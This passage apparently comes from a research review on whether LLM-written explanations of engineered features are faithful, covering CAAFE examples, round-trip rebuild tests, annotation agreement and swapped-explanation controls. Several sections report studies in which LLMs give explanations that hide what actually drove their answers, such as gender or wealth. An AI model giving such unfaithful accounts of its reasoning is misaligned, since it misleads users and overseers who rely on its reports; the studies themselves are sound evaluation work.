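A lower score on one dataset doesn't always mean a worse answer, because the highest possible score varies between datasets. A key variable gets 1 if the model ranks it first, and loses 1 divided by the number of columns for each place below that. The diabetes dataset has eight columns and four key variables, so a perfect ranking gives them 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.625, an average of 0.81. In a dataset on blood donors, with four columns and three key variables, the best possible average is 0.75.

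For cut-offs, the score is 1 minus the error as a share of the variable's range. If body mass index ran from 20 to 60 and the best cut-off was 30, a model's answer of 25 would score 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. That score is high even though 25 and 30 are the usual thresholds for overweight and obesity, which doctors treat very differently.

No model was reliable at all three tasks. Without example rows, GPT-3.5-Turbo was the best at finding key variables but much worse at stating relationships. DeepSeek-7B did worst overall and often labeled relationships "neutral". Mistral-7B sometimes invented answers for a heart attack dataset with 111 columns and an unfamiliar dataset on soybean varieties. Qwen2.5-7B did consistently well on the diabetes and blood donor datasets but not on two others. All six models are more than two years old, and current ones may be more stable.

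Lim and Yoon then varied the prompts for GPT-3.5-Turbo and found that giving it more information did not always help. Longer descriptions of the columns lowered its scores for key variables on the blood donor and soybean data. On a credit dataset, adding example rows made its choice of key variables less accurate and less consistent. On most datasets, the choice of examples affected its answers about relationships and cut-offs more than the number of examples did. An LLM's account of why a feature matters may therefore depend partly on which rows were in the prompt.

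Lim and Yoon also used the three checks to select features. They had an LLM write ten sets of if-then rules for each dataset, scored every set on its variables, relationships and cut-offs, and made predictions with only the best three. On the credit data with four labelled examples, this raised the ROC AUC from 52.3% to 57.8%, their largest relative gain. The result is uncertain because it comes from three runs with standard deviations of 8.4 and 5.4 points. On the diabetes data, using only the best three sets changed the ROC AUC by at most about one point.

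## Why an unfaithful explanation can still be rated clear

An LLM's explanation of why a feature matters can change with the example rows in its prompt, but readers see only one version. If that version is fluent and fits what they already believe, they will probably rate it as clear. The rating doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because the rating procedure doesn't include checking it against the feature.

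### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Researchers had often confused the two. For a feature, faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the feature computes and how the model uses it.

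An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, or the reverse. A program trained to imitate human explanations will produce convincing ones, but they need not reflect the model's reasoning. Chen, Zhong and colleagues point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly faithfully, but nobody can read them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend and believes a convincing but wrong account of how the model reached it.

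Clarity differs slightly from plausibility. A reader can understand the sentence "borrowers with odd account numbers repay more often" without believing it. But raters judge both from the text and what they already know, so an unfaithful explanation can be rated highly on either.

### What an explanation can get wrong

An explanation can make claims about what a feature computes, what it refers to, and why it helps the model. One of the examples that Hollmann and colleagues print from CAAFE seems to get all three wrong. The data are finished games of tic-tac-toe, and the model has to predict whether x has won. GPT-4 added a column called "number-of-o-wins":

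| Claim | The LLM's text | The code and data |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | "Number of ways o can win on the board" | The number of lines already filled with the value 2 |
| What it refers to | Player o | Almost certainly player x |
| Why it helps | It can help predict whether o has won | The target is whether x has won |

The prompt lists each square as 0, 1 or 2 but doesn't specify which number stands for which player. The LLM assumed that 2 meant o. In the prompt's first example game, two squares are 0, presumably empty, so somebody must have completed a line. The only line is a bottom row of 2s, and the board has four 2s and three 1s. Since x always moves first, 2 must be x. The validation ROC AUC rose from 0.987 to 1.000 when the program added this column, which makes sense if it counts x's completed lines. The column's name and comment are easy to read, and the program kept them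 along with the code.

Other explanations are incomplete rather than false. For data about spaceship passengers, CAAFE produced the feature "AgeGroup", described as "categorizes passengers into age groups". The description leaves out the boundaries, which are 12, 18, 35 and 60. By default, the function in the code includes each group's upper boundary, so an 18-year-old counts as a "Teen". It also excludes the lowest group's lower boundary, so passengers aged 0, including one of the three sample passengers, get no group.

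An incomplete explanation leaves readers unable to work out some values, while a false one leads them to the wrong values. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations always lose some information because they are approximations, so they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of passing or failing each explanation. An omission can still mislead readers who assume that the explanation covers everything important.

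### The argument in four steps

1. A clarity rating depends only on the text and the reader.
2. If someone changes the computation but keeps the text, the rating therefore stays the same.
3. LLMs write fluent, conventional text whether or not it matches the computation.
4. A high rating is therefore compatible with an unfaithful explanation.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps alone. The point about LLMs matters because it means the problem is likely to occur in practice. If authors wrote clearly only when they were right, clarity would be good evidence that an explanation is faithful.

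Suppose an LLM writes this sentence for a model of loan repayment: "Debt burden shows how heavily a borrower's debts weigh on them, and heavily burdened borrowers are more likely to miss payments." The sentence could accompany debt divided by income, or debt divided by the number of accounts:

| | Debt | Income | Accounts | Debt / income | Debt / accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $20,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
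| Ben | $15,000 | $25,000 | 5 | 0.6 | 3,000 |

The first formula gives Ben the heavier burden, as most readers would expect. The second gives Ana more than three times Ben's value, because it measures the average debt per account. Raters who see only the sentence cannot tell which formula it describes, so their average rating should be the same for both, apart from chance.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and others showing that a method explains nothing about a model if the method's output does not change when the model's weights are randomized. Similarly, a rating that stays the same when the formula changes contains no information about the formula.

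### How well the premises hold

Ratings of names and descriptions depend only on the text and the reader, as do links to domain concepts that someone has made from the name alone. Measures calculated from the formula can change when the formula does. The complexity score would stay the same here, because both formulas divide one column by another, but a record of the source columns would change from debt and income to debt and accounts. The units would also change, from years for debt divided by annual income to dollars per account for debt divided by accounts.

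It also doesn't apply if raters can see the formula. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. Their argument is convincing for neural networks but less so for short formulas. Most people who saw "debt / number of accounts" next to the sentence about debt burden could spot the problem. They would have much more trouble with MULTI_AXIS_RISK_COMPOSITE, and even a short formula doesn't show why a feature helps the model.

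Experts may notice errors that other people miss. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might convince a layperson while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. But experts can only compare the text with what they know about the subject. The sentence about debt burden is sensible finance, so a banker would have no reason to object to it without seeing the formula or some values. Seeing a "burden" of 10,000 would probably make them suspicious. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite a study by Kaur and others in which machine learning experts trusted explanations too much.

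An unfaithful explanation can help people make better decisions, so testing whether decisions improve doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights were unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

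One small study comes close to testing whether ratings stay the same when faithfulness changes. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training LLMs so that their explanations rely on the same parts of the input as their answers. Three people rated 80 explanations for plausibility, and the average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones. The study only checked that training hadn't made the text worse, and ratings this close to the maximum left little room for an improvement to show.

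Stronger evidence supports the claim that LLMs can write convincing text for either side. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 common-sense questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. For a question about where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, GPT-4o wrote that a bedroom was a good answer because it is a private space, and a bad one because many households share bedrooms.

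People then rated how plausible the answers were on a five-point scale. Compared with ratings from an earlier study without arguments, a supporting argument raised the average for wrong answers by almost half a point, and an opposing argument lowered the average for right answers by more than a full point. Supporting arguments also slightly lowered the ratings of right answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt it. An LLM can likewise write reasonable-sounding descriptions of a feature that contradict each other, although the participants in this study rated only answers.

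### How LLMs come to write such text

LLMs learn from huge amounts of human writing, and developers often train them further on human feedback. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that this training teaches LLMs to produce coherent, human-like reasoning but doesn't ensure that the reasoning matches how the models reach their answers.

The prompts used by feature generators add to the problem. CAAFE's template puts the comment before the code, so the LLM describes a feature before writing it. Abhyankar and colleagues explicitly tell the LLM to use its prior knowledge of the subject. This knowledge can produce good features, but it also supplies a standard explanation for almost any familiar column name. For example, an LLM can explain why debt matters for loan repayment without any data on the borrowers.

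Some systems give the LLM more information. In later rounds, Barlier and Skrlj describe the model's mistakes to the LLM, such as pairs of cases that the model ranked in the wrong order. This gives the LLM some evidence about what would improve the model, but the feedback is based on the model's predictions, so it doesn't show whether a description matches its feature.

Short explanations also tend to leave out how the parts of a formula combine. An LLM might describe (220 − Age − MaxHR) × Oldpeak as "combines a low maximum heart rate with ST depression". Readers could reasonably expect a patient with a very low maximum heart rate to get a high value, but the value is zero whenever Oldpeak is zero. Explanations can omit coefficients too. If a score is 0.9 times one ratio plus 0.1 times another, "combines both ratios" suggests that they matter equally. The closest evidence comes from LLMs that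 turn the output of other explanation methods into prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Serafim and others, who found that such text can omit causal claims, overinterpret them, or invent them.

Explanations can also show readers what is wrong with a feature. Hollmann and colleagues made up a dataset in which the model had to predict whether someone was a doctor or a nurse from their first name. In the sample rows, all the women were nurses and had names ending in "a". GPT-4 proposed a feature for names ending in "a" and commented that such names might be more common among women and that there might be a gender bias in these professions.

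### Evidence from LLMs that explain their own answers

Most research on unfaithful explanations concerns LLMs that answer a question and then explain the answer. These studies show that LLMs can give unfaithful explanations, but not how often they misdescribe a feature.

A 2023 study by Turpin and others used prompts designed to bias LLMs' answers. In one test, the first option was correct in every example in the prompt. The LLMs then chose the first option more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations justified the choice without mentioning its position.

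In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a more general test, which they illustrate with a question about whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman is more qualified to be a nurse. GPT-3.5 chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

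The full test has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders, and writes versions that change or remove one concept at a time.
2. The LLM being tested answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. The researchers estimate each concept's effect, which is how much the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. GPT-4o identifies which concepts each explanation presents as influential.
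4. Faithfulness is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. It is 1 if the two match perfectly and negative if the explanations mostly cite concepts that matter less.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They give these estimates of faithfulness, with 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
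|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain. All the estimates are positive, so the explanations had some connection to what influenced the answers, but they could still be badly wrong on individual questions.

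In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The LLM has to decide who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. They also never mentioned the event itself, which had an effect of 0.03. Across these three concepts, the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations mentioned it is −0.5. The published estimate, which also draws on the other questions, is −0.34.

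GPT-4o almost always answered that the answer was undetermined and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught it to avoid such judgments when social identity was involved.

A medical question described a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused treatment and food. The patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never cited it and always cited the vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor would probably find the vital signs sensible to mention.

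The test used small samples, GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions, and the method can't always separate correlated concepts. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that LLMs can react to small changes in wording, which could look like an effect of the concept. The three models are now at least two years old. Matton and colleagues didn't have people rate the explanations, so their results show that explanations were unfaithful but not how convincing they were.

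Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions, had people read the models' explanations of their answers, and tested whether these people could infer how the model would answer related questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it might be hard to find a BLT in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork isn't commonly eaten. A reader would infer that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation misled people about the model even though its facts about Morocco were true.

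When people could draw an inference from an explanation about general knowledge, the inference was right about 80% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, since the questions had only two possible answers. Ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with the accuracy of these inferences (0.012). The raters agreed with each other much more (0.388), so noise in the ratings can't fully explain the result.

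### Whether more convincing explanations are also more faithful

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness. They tested Gemma-2, an open-weight LLM, in three sizes, each with and without training to follow instructions. For each question, they replaced some important words, then restored parts of the model's original internal activity one at a time to see which parts brought back the original output. They did this for both the answer and the explanation, and counted an explanation as more faithful if the same parts mattered for both.

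Yeo and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how plausible explanations were. On the two benchmarks where they compared plausibility with faithfulness, more plausible explanations tended to be more faithful, and larger models and those trained to follow instructions scored higher on both measures. They urge caution because the sample is small. Another reason for caution is that one of the six plausibility criteria was whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making. GPT-4o was given the question, the answer and some reference explanations, but nothing about the model's internal activity, so its rating on that criterion could only be a guess.

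The conflict with Chen and colleagues may be smaller than it seems. Yeo and colleagues compared models of different quality, while Chen and colleagues compared different explanations of the same question. Better models could write more convincing and more faithful explanations on average, even if the most convincing explanation of a particular answer is no more faithful than the others.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs make small edits to a text that were meant to change their own answer about it, such as whether a film review was positive. An edit was faithful if the answer changed. Larger models made more faithful edits, and their edits more often fell on words that people had marked as important. However, when the researchers first asked a model to identify the key reasons for its answer, its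 edits matched the words people had marked more closely but changed the answer less often.

*ICE* (2026), which studied highlighted words rather than written explanations, also reports no significant correlation between how faithful the highlights were and how well they matched people's choices. The correlations across examples were between −0.02 and 0.04 in all three models.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test relies on indirect evidence and that conclusions can vary between tasks and models. In Yeo and colleagues' results on common-sense questions, for example, the largest Gemma-2 model trained to follow instructions scored second-highest of the six models on their measure and lowest on an older one.

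Even if clarity ratings had a reliable positive correlation with faithfulness, an unfaithful explanation could still be rated highly. The ratings would be weak evidence of faithfulness, which might help a developer choose between LLMs, but someone reviewing 46 features from the same LLM would learn little from them about which descriptions are wrong.

Newer research also shows that explanations can be useful despite their errors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on tabular data about subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other LLMs predicted how each model would answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

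gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. In a separate study with human participants, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that explanations made people more confident and their predictions more accurate.

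Mayne and colleagues found that between 5% and 15% of the explanations they tested were highly misleading, meaning that all five LLMs predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

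These gains may not carry over to generated features. A model that explains its own answer may have some access to how it reached that answer. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. An LLM that writes a feature for a separate classifier can in principle describe the feature's computation correctly, because it wrote the code. But when it explains why the feature helps the classifier, it is describing another model without that kind of access.

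## Checking an explanation against the feature it describes

When a feature has an explicit recipe, anyone can run the recipe and compare its output with what an explanation led them to expect. Suppose an LLM describes body mass index as "weight relative to height", and a reader takes that to mean weight divided by height:

| | Weight | Height | Weight / height | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
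| Ines | 60 kg | 1.50 m | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Tom | 80 kg | 1.90 m | 42.1 | 22.2 |

The reader would rank Tom above Ines, but Ines has the higher index, and only she is over the usual threshold of 25 for overweight. The phrase isn't strictly false, since dividing by the square of height also relates weight to height. The mistake appears only when someone uses the phrase to calculate values.

### The faithfulness gap

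Mayrhuber and colleagues turn this comparison into a number. A person or an LLM first rebuilds the feature from its explanation alone. The faithfulness gap is then the largest difference between the rebuilt feature g and the original feature f, over all the inputs x that the feature might receive:

gap = max |g(x) − f(x)|

The rebuilt index is 13.3 too high for Ines and 19.9 too high for Tom, so the gap would be 19.9 if they were the only two patients. An explanation counts as faithful if the gap is no larger than a tolerance chosen in advance.

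Because the gap is a maximum, one badly wrong case can fail an explanation that is right in every other case. The gap also penalizes some differences that may not matter. Someone who calculates body mass index in pounds and inches and forgets the conversion factor gets values about 703 times too small, but still ranks the patients correctly. A developer who cares mainly about the order could also report a rank correlation.

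### A round trip through words

A round-trip test rebuilds a feature from its explanation and compares the two. Mayrhuber and colleagues automated it for formulas that PySR had fitted to data. Their formulas were small predictive models, but the same procedure works for a single engineered feature:

1. An LLM called the explainer receives the formula and describes it at the lowest of five levels of detail.
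2. A second LLM, the validator, reads the description and writes down the formula it implies.
3. A program calculates both formulas for 200 random inputs, spread evenly over each variable's range, and finds the largest difference.
4. If the difference is at most 2% of the standard deviation of the prediction target, the description passes. If not, the validator can try once more, and then the explainer moves up a level.

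The researchers used five datasets, with ten fitted formulas for each and five attempts to explain each formula, which makes 250 runs. The table shows the level at which each run first passed:

| Level | What the explainer has to describe | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend | 10 | 4% |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect | 133 | 53% |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects | 33 | 13% |
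| 3 | Nonlinear effects and interactions | 23 | 9% |
| 4 | The full formula, term by term | 11 | 4% |
| None | | 40 | 16% |

Overall, 84% of the runs passed. On the hardest dataset, where the formulas had 12 to 17 nodes and were meant to approximate a sine wave, only 62% passed. On the easiest, PySR always found the same formula, x₁ × x₂, and every run passed.

A pass shows only that the explanation matches the formula. On one dataset, 90% of the runs passed even though the formulas accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation in the target. The formula x₁ × x₂ was a simplification of a longer one that the researchers had used to generate the data, so a reader of its explanation would correctly understand the fitted model but not how the data were generated.

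### What short explanations leave out

Descriptions of the overall trend did worst, passing in only 10 of 250 runs, although readers are likely to find these short, easy explanations the clearest. A trend description can fail even if it is true, because it may fit several formulas. "Heavier people score higher and taller people score lower" is true of body mass index, but also of weight divided by height and weight minus height, so a reader couldn't tell which formula it describes.

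A round trip therefore fails incomplete explanations as well as false ones. A fairer test for a short explanation would check only what the explanation states. For the sentence above, a program could raise the weight while holding the height fixed and confirm that the index rises, then vary the height while holding the weight fixed and confirm that the index changes as described. A developer could then label the sentence "true but not enough to calculate the value", which is more useful to readers than a fail.

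The success at level 1 is also less impressive than it looks. The tolerance is so strict that the validator needs almost exact coefficients. If the standard deviation were 5, the tolerance would be 0.1, and describing a coefficient of 0.37 as "about 0.4" would cause an error of 1.5 for an input of 50. Statements about direction aren't that precise, and neither are the words "strong", "moderate" and "weak", which the level 2 prompt specifies. Most of the descriptions that passed must therefore have contained the numbers, probably by quoting each term. An explanation can pass by restating the formula in words, which helps the validator but not a reader who couldn't follow the formula.

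Mayrhuber and colleagues didn't test any of the explanations on people. They list a study with experts as future work, to find out whether level 1 descriptions are useful or whether longer ones would be easier to understand. Even without such a study, a round trip could limit copying, for instance by rejecting explanations that contain operators or more than two numbers, though the pass rate would fall.

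### Weaknesses of the automated test

The explainer and the validator were the same model, Llama 3 8B, with different prompts and settings, so they can share misunderstandings. If the explainer writes "weight relative to height", the validator may square the height because it was trained on thousands of texts about body mass index. The explanation would then pass, although a person might read it as weight divided by height. A validator from another company would share fewer habits with the explainer but would still have learned the standard formula. Replacing "weight" and "height" with neutral names such as "A" and "B" would remove the cue to use that formula.

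The second attempt also gives the validator information that readers don't have. The prompt includes the wrong formula from the first attempt and the size of the error, so the validator can correct its answer without finding anything new in the explanation. Most of the successful runs passed on the first attempt, and a developer who wants a strict test could count only those.

Chance also affects the results. On four of the five datasets, the level needed to pass varied more between repeated attempts to explain the same formula than between different formulas. A single failure may therefore be due to an unlucky attempt by the LLM rather than a formula that is hard to explain. Llama 3 8B is also small and more than two years old, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes in both roles.

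Random inputs can miss errors that affect few cases. If the rebuilt feature is wrong for 1% of the input range, a test of 200 random inputs will miss the error 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). CAAFE's "AgeGroup" column, described earlier, puts 18-year-olds in the teenage group. An explanation that put them in the next group would be wrong only at exactly 18, which random decimal ages would almost never include. Testing on real rows, plus every boundary value in the code, would catch the error.

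Boundary cases matter in practice because LLMs often describe what a formula usually does. Zou, Utke and colleagues (2026), in *PromptFE*, present a generator in which an LLM writes a formula, a description and a reason why the feature is useful, all in one answer. In their example, from data on credit card customers, the formula is:

September bill × log |September bill − August bill|

According to the description, the feature takes the log of the difference between the bills and multiplies it by the September bill. The description leaves out the absolute value, which the system applies before every logarithm. For a customer whose bill fell from 2,000 to 1,000, following the description means taking the logarithm of −1,000, which is undefined. The actual feature has a value of about 6,900, the same as for a customer whose bill rose from 0 to 1,000. A round trip would expose the omission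 at once, because many customers' bills fall. Zou and colleagues' system tests whether each formula improves predictions but doesn't compare the formula with its description.

### Checking values that an LLM assigns

When an LLM fills in a column by reading text, the column has a definition in plain words and no formula to rebuild, so the main question is whether the values follow the definition. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write sets of ten yes-or-no definitions, such as whether a news item contains sports terminology, and then apply them to every text. A simple linear model made predictions from the answers. The prompt ruled out definitions that require counting or subjective judgment.

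Butler and colleagues warn that wrong answers from the LLM would corrupt an otherwise transparent model, and recommend checking the answers separately from the model's predictions. This would be easy for one of their datasets, which consists of credit reports turned into text. The definitions include "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15", which one line of code can check exactly.

A column can predict an outcome well without measuring what its definition describes. Balek and colleagues compared their LLM's "grammar" column for research abstracts with the output of LanguageTool, a grammar checker, and found a correlation of only 0.141. Yet the LLM's column had a correlation of 0.218 with the grades that experts had given the articles, while LanguageTool's output had almost none. The LLM may have caught errors that the checker missed, or it may have marked down abstracts that were weak in other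 ways. Someone who knows grammar would have to read a sample of the abstracts to find out which.

Researchers usually check a definition by having several people apply it to the same texts and comparing their answers. Raw agreement can be misleading when a feature is rare. Two coders who each answer "yes" at random for 10% of the texts will agree on about 82% of them. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, described earlier, and Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale.

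Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no concept from each of 14 political science studies, wrote a codebook for it, and had 13 LLMs code 100 texts per study. The three researchers coded the same texts without discussing them. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed more with each other, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every LLM except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same LLMs scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The LLMs also disagreed with each other most on the texts the researchers disagreed about.

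These results show that a definition can read well and still be too unclear for people to apply consistently. For "emotive rhetoric", pairs of coders agreed on an average of 53% of the texts, no better than chance (an alpha of −0.02). For another concept, an opponent's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a second codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. Low agreement between people is therefore a reason to rewrite the definition before blaming the LLM. The human figures are probably lower than a trained team would achieve, because the coders had no practice round.

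LLMs do much worse on harder material. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested seven LLMs on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. On 115 features coded by an expert, the LLMs' average F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. F1 combines the share of an LLM's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The best models did fairly well on features the texts state outright, such as dancing, but badly on those readers must infer, such as psychological discomfort.

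Two people coded six further features about synchronized behavior, and the LLMs tended to do better where the people agreed more. But the LLMs agreed with each other far less than the two people did (an average kappa of 0.23 against 0.57), and they more often reported behavior that was absent. This conflicts with the political science results, where most LLMs did about as well as people. The ritual features were more numerous and often had several possible values, and longer texts lowered the scores. Agreement measured on one kind of text therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement on another.

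Middle categories cause particular trouble. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, had LLMs judge whether a student's answer contained a given idea fully, partly or not at all. Seven people labelled 50 pairs of answers and ideas in each of three subjects, and the researchers compared three LLMs with the majority vote. They used a version of kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily:

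| Subject | Weighted kappa, three LLMs |
|---|---|
| Science | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Reading, informational texts | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Reading, literature | 0.49 to 0.82 |

For the "partly" category alone, F1 scores ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. In science, GPT-4.1-mini used this category for 12.6% of pairs and people used it for 3.7%. A Llama model trained on o4-mini's labels agreed with people much better on literature than o4-mini did, which looks like noise from the small samples of 50.

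Human labels are not always better than an LLM's. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study of linking text to a list of car features, reports a kappa of 0.682 between an LLM and people and 0.641 between people. Most of the disagreements the researchers audited were human mistakes or cases where someone had included features that were only implied.

Another option is to remove the LLM from the final step. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had an LLM write rules as code, including text search patterns such as one that finds a high creatinine value in a patient's notes. Anyone can rerun such a rule and get the same answer, and a programmer can see exactly what it matches. The plain-language description then needs checking again, because a rule described as "high creatinine" might miss notes that abbreviate the word.

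### Swapping explanations

Readers' task performance can also show whether an explanation carries information. In a swapped-explanation control, some readers get the right explanation and others get one for a different feature or case. If both groups do equally well on a task, the content of the explanation isn't helping them.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used this control with explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were two LLMs, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. In the first experiment, they estimated how far off each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They were right 39% of the time with an explanation and 42% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, some explanations came from a different forecast. Accuracy was about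 the same with the right explanation, a swapped one or none, but any text raised the LLMs' confidence.

The result is weak evidence about whether people would benefit. An explanation of why a forecast was high may also contain nothing about how wrong the forecast was, so perhaps no explanation could have helped with the first task. When people are given an explanation of a feature, a better task is to work out the feature's value, which a good explanation should make possible.

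The result also depends on which explanation is swapped in. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 LLMs whether answers to questions about images were correct. The LLMs rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no explanation, and 29.7% when given a plausible explanation written for the wrong answer. When the explanation came from a different question, all 14 became more likely to reject answers, including correct ones.

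The LLMs in that study detected text about the wrong image, while Lukassen and colleagues' LLMs were as confident with a swapped text as with the correct one. One likely reason is that all the electricity explanations covered the same nine variables and sounded alike. As with shuffled names, swapping explanations between similar features is the harder control. For example, the explanation of debt divided by income could be attached to debt divided by the number of accounts.

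Asking readers whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for checking it against the feature. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with placebo ones, which look like explanations but give no useful information. Participants' satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly.

### Having people predict a feature's values

The most direct way to test an explanation with people is to have them use it, as in the simulatability studies described earlier. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test for models. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input and its output, then predict the output after a change. For body mass index, people might predict Ines's index in forward simulation, and how it would change if she lost 5 kg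 in counterfactual simulation. Researchers use related tests based on activations for units in neural networks.

People may be able to answer without the explanation, so the test needs a baseline. For example, a doctor who sees the name "BMI" can already calculate it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains LLMs to behave as their explanations describe, uses a score based on how much the explanation improves predictions, similar to the gain described earlier. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has people predict a model's answers first without its explanation and then with it. Their improvement could partly come from practice, and a second group given a swapped explanation in the second round would show how much.

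The choice of cases can decide the result. If two people have the same height, the heavier one has both the higher body mass index and the higher weight-to-height ratio, so a reader with the wrong formula still answers correctly. A developer can find pairs that expose the mistake by writing down the most likely misreading as a formula and searching the data for rows that it ranks differently from the correct formula. With ten such pairs, someone who guesses will get at least nine right only about 1% of the time.

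### Why the feature helps

A round trip cannot check the reason given for a feature. For the credit card feature, the LLM wrote that it captures changes in spending, and that large fluctuations may indicate financial distress. Suppose someone adds the missing absolute value to the description, so that the rebuilt formula matches perfectly. The reason could still be wrong:

| | August bill | September bill | Change | Feature value |
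|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | 99,000 | 100,000 | +1% | about 691,000 |
| Second customer | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% | about 13,800 |

The second customer's bill doubled, but the first customer's feature value is 50 times higher because the formula multiplies by the size of the bill. The feature mostly measures how much people owe, and that may be why it improves predictions, if it does.

Testing the reason requires data on who defaulted. A developer could check whether customers with large changes default more often than others with similar bills, and whether the feature improves a model that already has the September bill. Butler and colleagues' system includes a related check, which removes one feature at a time and measures the change in accuracy. This shows whether a feature adds anything the others don't, but it doesn't test the LLM's reason, because the change in accuracy would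 be the same whatever reason the LLM gave.

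## LLM-written labels for features inside neural networks

A feature inside a neural network has no readable formula. People usually learn about such a feature from a short label, such as "names of months", which an LLM wrote after seeing some of the texts that activate the feature. A wrong label is therefore harder to notice than a wrong explanation of body mass index, which anyone can check by calculating the index.

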